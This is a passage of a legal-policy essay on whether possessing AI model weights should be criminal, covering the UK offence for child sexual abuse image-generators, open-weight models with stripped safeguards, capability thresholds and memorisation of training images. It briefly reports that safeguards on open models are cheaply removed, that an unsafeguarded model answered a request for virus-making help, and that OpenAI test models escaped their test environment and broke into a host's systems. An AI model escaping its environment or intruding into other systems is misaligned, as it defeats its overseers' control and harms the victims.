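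Section 46A uses only the first part of that definition. A's general image model is like the kitchen knife. Nobody made the model to create CSA images, so A does not possess a CSA image-generator, however capable the model is. The Home Office's assurance that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" rests on the same reading. But because the section has no equivalent of the second part, it doesn't cover A's model even if A has firmly decided to use it for CSA images. A court could therefore convict C under the section, though C may have no plans for the adapter, but could not convict an A who plans to make CSA images, at least until A takes a further step.

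Fine-tuning the model for that purpose would be such a step, since A would then be adapting it. Typing a request would not. In *R v Formosa* (1990), the Court of Appeal considered a man who had filled an empty washing-up liquid bottle with acid, and whom prosecutors had charged with having a weapon "designed or adapted" to discharge a noxious liquid. The judges held that he had not adapted the bottle, because filling it did not alter it. By the same reasoning, a request leaves the weights exactly as they were. (A saved file of requests that A wrote for the purpose is another matter, because the file might itself be a thing made to facilitate the creation of CSA images.)

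The test is what somebody made the model for, not what it was trained on. Cross told the committee that the ban would cover "an AI model trained on abusive images". That is true of models whose makers chose those images to produce more of them. But in 2023 researchers at Stanford found abuse images in a huge public dataset that developers had used to train general image models, apparently without knowing what was in it. A test based on training data would have made criminals of a great many ordinary users, but the wording that Parliament chose does not.

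B's case is harder because it depends on why somebody fine-tuned the model on lawful adult pornography. If that person wanted only a better model for adult images, section 46A does not apply, even if the training also made the model better at producing illegal ones. But if the person wanted both kinds of image, the section probably does apply, because it doesn't say that CSA images must be the model's sole or main purpose. B would then possess a CSA image-generator despite using it only for lawful pictures, and would have to rely on the defence for people who did not know what they had and had no cause to suspect it.

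A court may also have trouble establishing what an anonymous maker intended. The weights are just numbers, so prosecutors would have to rely on evidence such as the file's name, its description, and messages in which the maker advertised it. This evidence will often be overwhelming for an adapter like C's, but for a model like B's it may consist of a vague description and some comments from other users.

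C's adapter is a CSA image-generator on any reading of the section, but the general model that C loads alongside it is not. The section does not cover D's language model, because nobody removed its safeguards in order to create CSA images.

### What the object shows about its owner

Supporters' main reason for convicting C without proof of intent is that an object made for a criminal purpose shows a criminal purpose. Section 46A is not entirely explicit about whose purpose that is. For making or adapting, it is the defendant's own, so the prosecution still has to prove something close to intent. For possession, it is the purpose of whoever made the object, who may be a stranger in another country. C's adapter is very clear evidence of what its maker wanted, but we still have to infer what C wants.

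A jury will often find it easy to infer that C meant to use the adapter, but it could then also convict C of possession with intent. Section 46A changes the result only where a jury would not be sure that C meant to use it. Some people in that position did mean to use it but were careful about what they wrote down. Others downloaded the adapter out of morbid curiosity, or once meant to use it but changed their minds and never deleted the file. No one knows how many people are in each group.

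Supporters can reply that the two kinds of mistake are not equally bad, because a guilty person who goes free may make images of real children, while an innocent person can avoid conviction by deleting a file. Deleting it takes seconds and loses nothing of value. If C knew what the adapter was, C can't blame a conviction on bad luck. This argument seems right, though incomplete. Together with the complaint that real victims have against people who keep models of them, it makes a reasonable case for some possession offence.

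The reply is weaker as a case for exposing every possessor to five years in prison. It justifies convicting some people who never intended to make an image on the ground that they could easily have avoided conviction. That is a fair justification for a fine or a few months in prison, but it becomes less persuasive as the sentence gets longer. In practice, a judge could give a longer sentence to a possessor who evidently meant to use the model. But if intention is going to add years to a sentence, it would be better for the prosecution to charge it and for a jury to decide it.

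Parliament could have done this as the counterfeiting law does, with a low maximum sentence for knowing possession and a much higher one for possession with intent. Another of the Act's new offences already depends on intent. People who run or help to run online services for sharing abuse images face up to ten years in prison, but only if they intend to facilitate child sexual abuse. The Home Office evidently thought prosecutors could prove intent in those cases.

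### The contrast with fake intimate images

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers tools for making fake intimate images of people, often by turning a picture of someone clothed into a nude one. It uses the same wide definition of "thing", but Parliament drafted most of the rest quite differently.

| | Section 72: CSA images | Section 99: fake intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply | Offence | Offence |
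| Possessing | Offence | No offence |
| How a court decides what the tool is for | The section gives no test | What a reasonable person would think in all the circumstances |
| Defence of taking all reasonable steps against misuse | No | Yes, if the defendant proves it |
| Maximum sentence | Five years | Three years |
| In force | Not by 25 August 2026 | From 29 June 2026 |

Consent best justifies the difference. An adult can consent to an intimate image of themselves, so a tool that makes such images can have lawful users. That explains why a supplier has a defence if it took all reasonable steps, which it might do by checking that the person pictured has consented. No equivalent check could make a CSA image-generator acceptable, because a child's consent would not make the image lawful.

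The law on the images themselves also differs. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought into force offences of creating a fake intimate image of an adult and of asking someone else to create one. Those offences do not punish a person for keeping the image, whereas keeping a CSA image is a crime. It would be strange to punish people for having a tool that makes fake intimate images of adults when the law does not generally punish them for having the images.

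Still, the contrast is awkward for part of the supporters' case. Imagine a man who has an adapter trained on photographs of his former partner to produce sexual images of her without her consent. The adapter has no lawful use that anyone would care to defend, and she has the same kind of complaint against him as the survivor has against the stranger. Under section 99, whoever made the adapter for him may have committed a crime, but he does not commit one by keeping it. If the absence of a lawful use were enough to justify a possession offence, Parliament should have included him. More plausibly, Parliament thought the sexual abuse of children so much worse that it was prepared to punish people at an earlier stage and accept a few more convictions of people who would never have done anything. That choice is defensible, but its justification is the gravity of the harm rather than the tool's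 lack of a lawful use.

The absence of a reasonable-person test from section 72 is harder to explain. Under section 99, a supplier cannot escape liability by saying he thought of his product as a photo editor if everything about the way he sells it suggests otherwise. The same rule would be useful under section 72, particularly for models like B's. Without it, courts may look at what the maker actually intended, on the ground that Parliament knew how to write an objective test and did not write one here, or they may look at the features of the thing itself, as they do with flick knives. The first reading would probably be better for developers of general models, because section 72 gives them no defence for taking reasonable steps.

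The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) announced guidance for police forces on section 99 in October, less than four months after the offence began. Similar guidance on section 72 could at least settle how the police will approach models with a mixed purpose, although it would not bind the courts.

### Other countries

Few other legislatures have gone as far as the UK. The most similar law is in Tennessee, which in 2025 made it a felony to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software or other technology specifically designed to create AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Tennessee grades the three acts separately. Possession is in the lowest class of felony, which carries one to six years in prison, and production is in a class that starts at eight years. Knowledge is also an element of the Tennessee offence, whereas under the UK's section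 46A, a possessor who did not know must raise that as a defence.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing child pornography or helping to produce it. The state's attorney general enforces the rule through civil penalties. The Act doesn't mention possession, so it would not apply to C. Because it requires "sole intent", it also would not cover the person who fine-tuned B's model with two purposes in mind.

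A 2011 European Union directive requires member states to criminalise the possession of child sexual abuse images, including realistic ones of children who do not exist, but it predates image models by years and does not address them. The European Commission proposed a replacement in February 2024. When the European Parliament voted on its own version in June 2025, it added AI systems "designed or adapted primarily" for child sexual abuse offences. The word "primarily" would make the law more lenient towards systems with mixed purposes than the British wording does. In its announcement, Parliament described criminalising the use of these systems, which is a narrower aim than criminalising possession. In the second half of 2026, the IWF was still urging the EU to act, after finding more AI-made abuse images in six months than in the whole of the previous year.

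Australian law focuses on the material itself. In New South Wales, "child abuse material" can include electronic data, but the data must depict or describe a child in one of the forbidden ways, and a file of weights does neither in any ordinary sense. In July 2025 Kate Chaney, an independent member of the federal parliament, introduced a bill to close this gap. The bill would make using the internet or a phone network to download technology designed to create child abuse material an offence, punishable by up to fifteen years in prison. Because the offence is downloading the technology rather than possessing it, the bill would cover most people who have such a model, but perhaps not someone who received the file on a memory stick.

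Australia already bans possession of one purpose-made object in this area, the child-like sex doll. Possession has been a federal crime since 2019, also with a maximum sentence of fifteen years, and the test is whether a reasonable person would think it likely that somebody intended the doll for simulated sex. Nobody has to abuse a child to make or use a doll. If that offence is justified, an equally narrow ban on models seems justified too, since some of the models reproduce real victims. But C's adapter is harder to recognise than a doll because it looks like any other file.

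## The case for controlling possession of models with catastrophic capabilities

The case against D, who has a capable open-weight language model without its safeguards, depends on how bad the worst misuse could be. The argument against C, which depends on what somebody made the adapter for, doesn't apply to D because nobody made D's model to hurt anyone and many people use models like it for ordinary work.

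### Why punishment afterwards may be too late

Criminal law mostly punishes people after they have done something harmful or tried to. This works tolerably well for burglary, since the threat of prison deters some burglars and a single burglary does limited damage. It would work badly for a man-made pandemic, because punishment could not undo the deaths, and an attacker who is willing to die, or who thinks nobody will trace the outbreak, has little reason to fear prison.

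The police can sometimes stop an attacker during the preparations, but local weights make this harder. When someone asks a hosted model for help with a pathogen, the company has a record of the request and can refuse to help and tell the police. D runs the model locally, so D's questions stay on D's computer. The police may have nothing to notice until D starts buying materials, and a cyberattack may not require any purchases.

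The risk also depends on how many people have the file. Suppose each holder has a one-in-a-million chance of ever using it to start a deadly epidemic, and the holders act independently. With *n* holders, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which is about 10% for 100,000 holders and 63% for a million. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and the real one could be far lower, since few people can do the laboratory work. But the calculation shows that a group can be dangerous even if almost everyone in it is harmless, so D's good character does not fully answer the case for a rule about who may have the model.

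This argument depends on evidence that models add a good deal to what an attacker could already do with a library and a search engine. Without that evidence, the same calculation would seem to justify banning biology textbooks. A capable model may be able to look at a beginner's failed experiment and suggest what to try next, which a textbook can't do, and in a cyberattack a model can do much of the work itself.

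### What open-weight models add

The evidence is much better for cyberattacks than for biology. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. One of the institute's tests has 70 tasks, ranging from work that needs no technical skill to challenges for experts, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. On that test, an open-weight model released in June 2026 matched a closed one from February.

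In a joint report published on 20 November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party say that an American developer tested a new Chinese open-weight model in September. The model could write complete programs for breaking into computer systems without human help. It was about as good at this as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had been considered too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. The committees add that anyone can strip the Chinese model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

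In late September and early October, an attacker reportedly broke into large South Korean banks using an AI hacking tool that ran on a Chinese model. This suggests that criminals find such models useful, though we can't tell whether the attacker would have failed without one.

Developers can make a model less dangerous before they publish it, but perhaps not by much. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed cyberattack material from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%. The score probably stayed high because breaking into software takes many of the same skills as writing it, so a model that becomes much better at programming also becomes better at hacking, even if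 its developer leaves cyberattack material out of the training.

Some of the public evidence on biology is little more than anecdote. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, describes a test in which a researcher at a non-profit told a Chinese open-weight model without safeguards that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make a dangerous virus. The model answered, but the test does not show that the answer was correct or that a beginner could have followed it.

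Closed models provide better, though indirect, evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would give people with basic scientific training substantial help with such weapons. The research group Epoch AI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones in general ability since January, so open-weight models had probably overtaken Opus 4 by then. But general ability is only a rough guide to how useful a model is in a laboratory, and Anthropic's safeguards were a precaution against a danger it had not proven. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as proof of safety.

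The strongest argument for control is about biology, where one misuse could kill a great many people, but the strongest evidence is about hacking, where most attacks cause financial losses rather than deaths and defenders need the same tools as attackers. A serious attack on hospitals or a power grid could also kill people, but it is harder to argue that the first such attack would be beyond recovery.

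### How the law treats dangerous things

American law already punishes some possession of biological agents. Under § 175 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a person who knowingly possesses a biological agent, a toxin or a system for delivering one "for use as a weapon" can go to prison for life. In October 2001, after someone mailed anthrax to journalists and senators, Congress added a lesser offence, with a maximum of ten years, that doesn't require proof that the person planned an attack. It covers anyone who knowingly possesses an agent of a type or in a quantity that is not reasonably justified by a peaceful purpose, such as protective work or genuine research.

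Another section of the Code, § 175b, covers an official list of especially dangerous agents and toxins. Laboratories must register to hold them, and unregistered possession is itself a crime. Some people, including convicted felons, may not possess them at all.

Neither section covers weights, which are not an agent, a toxin or a delivery system. Congress could write a similar rule for models, but the peaceful-purpose test would be much less effective. Hardly anyone has an everyday use for anthrax, so a man who kept a jar of it in his garage would struggle to justify having it. D, however, can say that the model helps with programming or translates letters, and this may well be true. A jury would have to either accept almost any ordinary use as a justification, which would leave very few people guilty of the offence, or decide that D should have used a safer model for the same work. A legislature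 that wanted juries to apply the stricter test would have to write it into the statute.

The lesser offence in § 175 exempts an agent in its natural environment until somebody cultivates or extracts it, and this exemption would work better for AI models. A general model has similarly learned a lot of biology from its training data without anybody intending it as a weapon. A legislature could exempt such models but cover those that somebody has fine-tuned to bring out the dangerous knowledge.

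The law on explosives is closer to what supporters of a capability threshold want. In Britain, members of the public need a licence to possess certain ordinary chemicals above a set concentration, because people can make bombs from them. These chemicals are dual-use, with substantial lawful uses as well as criminal ones, as D's model is. The British rule shows that a state can require a licence for something useful without assuming that everyone who wants it plans to commit a crime. However, measuring what a model can do is much harder than measuring a chemical's concentration, which a chemist can do in minutes and get the same answer every time.

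Great Britain bans private citizens from having most handguns, and it requires anyone who owns a hunting rifle to hold a certificate and store the rifle securely. These rules are easier to justify for guns than for model weights because each gun is a separate object. When the police take a rifle from an unlicensed owner, there is one fewer rifle in private hands, but when they delete one person's copy of a model, every other copy still exists.

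### Punishing people for useful information

The English law closest to a ban on D's model is probably section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000*. It applies to anyone who collects or possesses information that is "likely to be useful" to someone carrying out or planning terrorism. Since 2019 it has also covered viewing such information online and has carried a maximum sentence of fifteen years. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the defendant had a terrorist purpose.

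The courts have narrowed the offence. In *R v AY* (2010), Lord Justice Hughes explained that the information must be of practical use to a terrorist in particular. The offence therefore covers a bomb-making manual but not a railway timetable, even though a bomber might consult one. The defendant must also know that he has the document and what kind of information it contains.

A person with a reasonable excuse is not guilty. The defendant only has to produce some evidence of the excuse, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Another section of the Act sets this rule, although the defence as worded seems to require him to prove the excuse. In 2019 Parliament added that journalism and academic research count as reasonable excuses. Hughes gave the example of a bomb disposal expert who studies home-made devices to teach soldiers how to disarm them. He accepted that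 an excuse becomes harder to make out as the information becomes more dangerous, but refused to limit the defence to official work. The defendant in that case had bomb-making manuals, which he said he had collected to help people in Somalia defend themselves against an invasion. The court held that a jury should decide whether this was a reasonable excuse.

Jonathan Hall, the lawyer who reviews the UK's terrorism laws for the government, concludes in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (2025) that section 58 would cover a model specially adapted to give terrorists attack-planning information. The model itself would be the useful information, even though the user would still have to ask it questions to get precise instructions. But a person does not commit the offence merely by developing a model that others could misuse.

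This helps D, because D's model is useful to people in general and removing its safeguards did not adapt it for terrorists. A prosecutor could reply that a model which will plan an attack on request is more useful to a terrorist than one that refuses, but the same is true of a laptop without parental controls. Under the current section 58, D is probably not guilty, but someone who keeps a model fine-tuned on attack manuals probably is.

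If Parliament wanted to cover D, it could copy section 58 and make it an offence to possess a model above a capability threshold without a reasonable excuse. But people would learn only at trial whether their excuse was good enough. A hospital's security team might be fairly confident of its excuse, but a self-taught hobbyist who wanted to see how the model's refusals worked would be risking up to fifteen years in prison.

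### Four rules that are easy to confuse

People who call for controls on dangerous weights may have very different laws in mind. Of these, only a flat ban or a licence requirement would make ordinary possession a crime.

| Rule | Who breaks it | Does D commit a crime just by keeping the file? | A similar existing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ban | Anyone who knowingly has a covered model | Yes | The British ban on most handguns |
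| Licence to hold | Anyone who has a covered model without a licence | Yes, unless D gets a licence | US registration for dangerous pathogens |
| Duty to secure | A holder who fails to protect the weights from theft | No, if D stores them safely | British rules on storing rifles |
| Ban on publication | Anyone who makes the weights public | No | The UK offence of supplying tools for fake intimate images |

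A flat ban is the hardest to defend because it would forbid lawful work for which D's model may be the best tool available. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), explains that companies with hosted models regularly refuse to help with authorised security testing, even when the tester has written permission. In its view, running open weights locally is currently the only reliable way to do that testing.

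A licensing scheme would allow approved people to possess these models. An official could check who the applicant was, what they wanted the model for and how they would store it, and licence holders would know in advance that they were acting lawfully. Duff and Marshall's argument about fair safety rules supports such a scheme, with a modest penalty for possessing a model without a licence. But the checks would take a lot of work, and if 50,000 people applied, officials would either spend years on them or approve almost everyone.

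A duty to secure the weights is one of the exceptions that Ashworth allows, because the wrong is the holder's own carelessness. The duty makes sense for a company with a powerful unpublished model, since a thief could copy in an afternoon what took months to train. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) examines a draft of the EU's voluntary code for AI developers that includes such commitments. But it makes no sense to require D to lock up a file that anyone can download. Secure storage also would not prevent every accident with a closed model. Mishcon de Reya describes how models that OpenAI was testing in 2026, with some of their refusals reduced, got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models.

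Under a ban on publication, the crime happens before D is involved. Özcan and colleagues propose a version that would let developers publish more capable models only after showing that the risks were under control. They point out that one company can now freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. De Gregorio would rather restrict particular abilities than whole models. For example, he suggests publishing most of a model but requiring a licence for the components most useful for attacks, though he admits this is technically difficult.

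People like D could still break a publication rule by accident, because many file-sharing programs upload pieces of a file to strangers while the user is downloading it. The law should therefore require that the person intended to publish the model, or at least knew they were doing so.

### What governments and companies have proposed

None of the main American proposals from 2025 and 2026 would clearly punish a private person for keeping a model on a home computer. The closest is a bill Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced in January 2025.

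The US Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would prohibit importing AI technology or intellectual property "developed or produced" in China. Anyone who wilfully broke the rule would face the criminal penalties in US export law, of up to twenty years in prison and a fine of a million dollars. The bill defines technology broadly enough to include hard drives and circuit boards made for AI.

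The bill does not mention downloading or possession. Downloading weights from a server in China would probably count as importing them. It is less clear whether downloading a Chinese model from an American server would count, because the bill does not define importing. A person who had downloaded the model before the ban took effect could keep it. The ban also depends on where a model comes from rather than how dangerous it is. It would cover a harmless translation model from China but would not cover an American one that could help to make a pathogen. In 2026 LegiScan, a service that tracks legislation, listed the bill as still with the Judiciary Committee, with no amendments. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

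The government went further in June 2026, but it acted against a company. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a Commerce Department directive of 12 June that required Anthropic to have a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The models were hosted and customers did not have the weights, so the directive restricted what Anthropic could provide and did not make possessing weights a crime.

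The House committees are worried about American companies that build their products on Chinese open-weight models. They compare this to the spread of cheap telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion to remove. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises some of their report's twelve recommendations, which include developing American open-weight models, requiring a list of the AI components in a product, and barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The bans would apply to contractors and operators of infrastructure such as power grids, but not to a private person with a Chinese model at home.

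SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants tighter controls on chip exports, action against companies that copy a rival's model by training on its answers, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, signed an open letter with Microsoft, Meta and others arguing that open-weight models should face no additional restrictions. Both companies have commercial interests here, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells more chips if more people run their own. But neither asked for a law against people like D.

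MacCarthy comes closer. He also thinks banning open-weight models in general would be a terrible idea, but he wants to outlaw individual models that fail a safety assessment. He compares this to gun control and to the law on child pornography, both of which punish possession. But when he explains how a ban would work, he talks about websites that host weights and companies that rent out computers. He doesn't say whether somebody who already had an outlawed model would have to delete it. That question matters most to D, and anyone who drafts such a ban will have to answer it.

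In Britain, the Home Office's *The Government Response to the Annual Report* (2025) accepted Hall's view that terrorism law is generally adequate when somebody intends a terrorist use. It said the department was considering legislation about people involved earlier, such as developers and data engineers, but it did not propose a new offence for possessors.

### A threshold that will not stay put

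Licensing or banning D's model requires a line between models that are dangerous enough to control and those that are not. The obvious threshold is the ability of the best closed models, since those worry governments most, but open-weight models would soon reach it. Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about that long. If a legislature in December 2026 set the threshold for hacking at the level of the best closed model then available, somebody would probably publish the weights of an equally capable one by the middle of 2027.

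A law can take longer to come into force than open-weight models take to reach the capabilities it restricts. MPs were examining the UK's ban on child sexual abuse image-generators in April 2025, and it was still not in force sixteen months later. If a bill on dangerous models took as long, open-weight models would cross its threshold after six or seven months and then have more than nine months to spread before anybody had to obey the law. When it took effect, it would apply to files that students, companies and hobbyists had downloaded lawfully and were using for other purposes.

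The problem would get worse every year. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the length of hacking tasks the best models can manage, measured by the time a human expert would need, has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models are about 5.7 months behind, so the best open model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed one. If a legislature set a threshold at the level of the best closed model and both trends continued, open models two years later could handle tasks about nine times as long as the threshold. By then the law might cover most of the models people wanted to use.

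Regulators could raise the threshold as closed models improve. That would keep the number of people who need a licence small, but the rule would no longer depend on how dangerous a model is. A model that could help someone kill thousands of people would become legal to possess without a licence because newer models were better at it.

Measurement is another difficulty. The same researchers found that one model could manage tasks of about three hours when it could process two million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), but more than ten hours when it could process ten million. The weights were identical in both tests, so whether D had a controlled model could depend on how much computing the tester would pay for. Moonshot's result on the hacking test raises a similar problem. With a threshold of 85%, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be legal at 81%, while the version with the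 cyberattack material, at 90.5%, would not. Somebody might close much of that gap with some fine-tuning without realising they had crossed a legal line.

Some rules use a proxy for a model's abilities, such as the amount of computing used to train it, instead of testing them directly. De Gregorio notes that this can catch an inefficient but harmless model and miss an efficient and dangerous one. A proxy like this would also be useless to D, who is unlikely to know how much computing the developer used.

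A published list of named models would have drawbacks, but it would be much better than a statute that mentions only a test score. It would be fairer to possessors because they could look up the file. The US list of dangerous pathogens works this way. The list of models would have to include modified copies, or people would escape it by changing a few weights, and someone with a renamed copy might not know it was listed. People who had downloaded a model before officials listed it would need time to delete it or apply for a licence.

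It may already be too late to set a useful threshold for hacking. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* takes this to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep such abilities from criminals. A better reason to let a hacking threshold rise is that defenders use the same models to find flaws in their own software, and an old model is less of a threat once they have fixed those flaws.

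A threshold for help with pathogens should stay fixed for years, unlike one for help with hacking, because vaccines take much longer than software updates. Developers might also find it easier to stay below the biological threshold, since a model can probably learn to write programs and translate letters without learning much virology, but can hardly learn to program well without learning a lot that is useful for hacking. If that is right, a fixed biological threshold would let developers keep publishing useful models, and most people with open-weight models would never have one that required a licence.

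## Whether weights are a tool or contraband

A capability threshold bans a model because of what people can do with it, while the UK's ban on child sexual abuse image generators depends on why someone made the model. The choice of test largely determines whether the law treats weights as a tool, which people may possess if they don't commit crimes with it, or as contraband, which nobody may possess regardless of intent.

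The US Supreme Court distinguished tools from contraband in 1965, in a case about a car in which police had found liquor without the state's tax seals. Possessing the liquor was itself a crime, but the Court wrote that "there is nothing even remotely criminal in possessing an automobile", even one used for smuggling. A's general image model looks like the car and C's adapter looks more like the liquor, but a court needs a definition that distinguishes them.

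A law can define a forbidden object by what it contains, as it defines heroin by its chemistry, or by what it does, as American law defines machine guns by their ability to fire more than one shot at a single pull of the trigger. It can also define the object by what it was designed for, which is the usual test for counterfeiting equipment, or by how sellers market it. Under American federal law, whether a glass pipe is drug paraphernalia depends partly on the advertising and on how the shop displays it.

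The table shows how each definition applies to the four possessors. For A, B and C, the forbidden subject is CSA images, and for D, it is help with weapons and cyberattacks.

| | Contents | Capability | Design | Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: general image model | Forbidden only if it has memorised an illegal image | Forbidden | Lawful | Lawful |
| B: model fine-tuned on adult pornography | Forbidden only if it has memorised an illegal image | Forbidden | Depends on what the person who fine-tuned it wanted | Depends on the description |
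| C: purpose-made adapter | Quite possibly forbidden | Forbidden, if the test counts the base model it needs | Forbidden | Usually forbidden, unless the supplier disguised it |
| D: language model without safeguards | Forbidden only if it has memorised a forbidden document | Forbidden | Probably lawful | Depends on whether anyone promoted it for crime |

### Whether a model contains its training images

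A model usually can't contain all the illegal images in its training data. A four-gigabyte model trained on two billion pictures has about two bytes for each, enough for two letters of text. If a model did contain the illegal images, possessing it would mean possessing them, and there would be no need for a new offence.

A model's weights can contain copies of a few items from its training data. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes how some training data affect the weights so strongly that people can extract them, which researchers call memorisation. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested an early open-weight image model on the 350,000 pictures that appeared most often in its training data. They generated 500 images for each and found 109 near-copies, mostly of pictures that appeared at least a hundred times.

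Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann (2024) use three terms for getting a memorised work out of a model. Extraction is when a user intentionally gets the model to produce a copy, regurgitation is when the model produces one regardless of the user's intent, and reconstruction is obtaining a copy by any method, including those that bypass the ordinary process of generating an output. These differences would matter a good deal to a criminal court, because an ordinary user can hardly be said to have a copy that only a specialist can reconstruct.

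Copyright judges have had to decide whether a memorised work is "in" the model. In Germany, GEMA, a society that collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. The Munich regional court ruled on 11 November 2025 (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*). GEMA's lawyers had asked two of OpenAI's models simple questions, such as what the words of a named song were, and the models had answered with recognisable versions of the lyrics.

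OpenAI said that its models only reflect patterns learned from all the training data, and that users can provoke outputs. To show this, it submitted a prompt made of thirteen riddles whose combined answers gave lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the example supported GEMA's case, because GEMA's lawyers had given the models far less help. They also ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex.

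The court held that the models contained copies. Under German copyright law a copy is any physical fixing of a work that lets people perceive it, directly or with a device. It didn't matter that nobody could point to a separate record of each song, since some JPEG files also scatter a picture's information through the file. An MP3 file discards part of the original recording and is still a copy. The judges added that a work can be in the model even if extracting it requires special knowledge, such as full access to the weights.

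The ruling was under appeal in April 2026, and legal scholars disagree about it, according to lecture slides by the German law professor Förster (2026). One finds its core convincing, while another objects that the weights do not represent any particular work. The same court applied its view to a music generator in LG München I (2026), its 31 July judgment against the American company Suno.

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" and that Stability AI had broken the law by bringing it into the country. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, can be an "article" under the copyright statute. But she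 held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and on the evidence the weights had never contained or stored Getty's pictures (Adde, 2026).

The Suno and London rulings conflict less than The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) claims when it says that the first directly contradicts the second. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* points out that Getty never argued that the model was or included a copy of its pictures. Getty argued instead that no copy was necessary, because making the model would have infringed its copyright if that had happened in the UK. So the London judge did not have to decide what follows when somebody proves that a model has memorised a particular picture, as GEMA proved about its lyrics.

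Getty got permission to appeal in December 2025, and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026). If the court accepts Getty's argument, a model could be an "infringing copy" even if it contains no copy of any work. That would be a strange precedent for criminal law, and prosecutors should not rely on it.

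The EU's highest court may not settle the matter soon either. *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* is a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. On 3 November 2026 the court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar (2026), recommended that the judges not answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. He discussed the questions anyway, but warned that some of his views were provisional. American courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy. Lemley and Cooper expect those courts to say that a model contains a work only if the work is straightforward to extract, although they find this unsatisfying as policy.

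### Whether holding a model could mean holding illegal images

The question became less theoretical in December 2023, when David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published a study that found abuse images in a public training dataset. The dataset contained captions and links to more than five billion pictures on the web. Thiel found 3,226 entries, roughly one in 1.8 million, that he suspected were child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them.

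The non-profit that published the dataset withdrew it within days. In August 2024 it released a new version without 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations, including the IWF. Thiel had also recommended that people stop distributing models based on the old dataset unless they had added safeguards. But withdrawing the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on it, which many people had downloaded.

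Thiel pointed out that anyone who had used the links to download the pictures probably had illegal images on a disk. Someone with only a trained model is in a different position. On Carlini's figures, the model is very unlikely to have memorised a picture that appeared only once or twice among billions. It may have memorised one that appeared hundreds of times, and abuse images do circulate in many copies, so nobody can rule out memorisation for every model.

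An English prosecutor might try to use the definition of a photograph in the Protection of Children Act 1978, which includes data stored electronically that is "capable of conversion into a photograph". A similar rule covers computer-made images that look like photographs. American federal law has nearly the same wording. Weights are stored data, and a computer can turn them into a picture. Read literally, the definition would mean that A and everyone else with a capable image model already possess an indecent image.

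That reading can't be right. Opening a JPEG file gives the same picture every time. A's model can produce a lighthouse, a birthday cake or almost anything else, depending on what A types, so most of what makes a picture illegal comes from the request. Parliament also plainly did not think it had banned these models in 1978, since it would then have had little need to mention possession in section 72.

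A memorised image is a harder case, because a short and innocent prompt might reproduce it. Almost all of the picture then comes from the model, so prompting it is much more like opening a file. The riddles in the Munich case suggest a sensible test, which is how much of the result came from the request.

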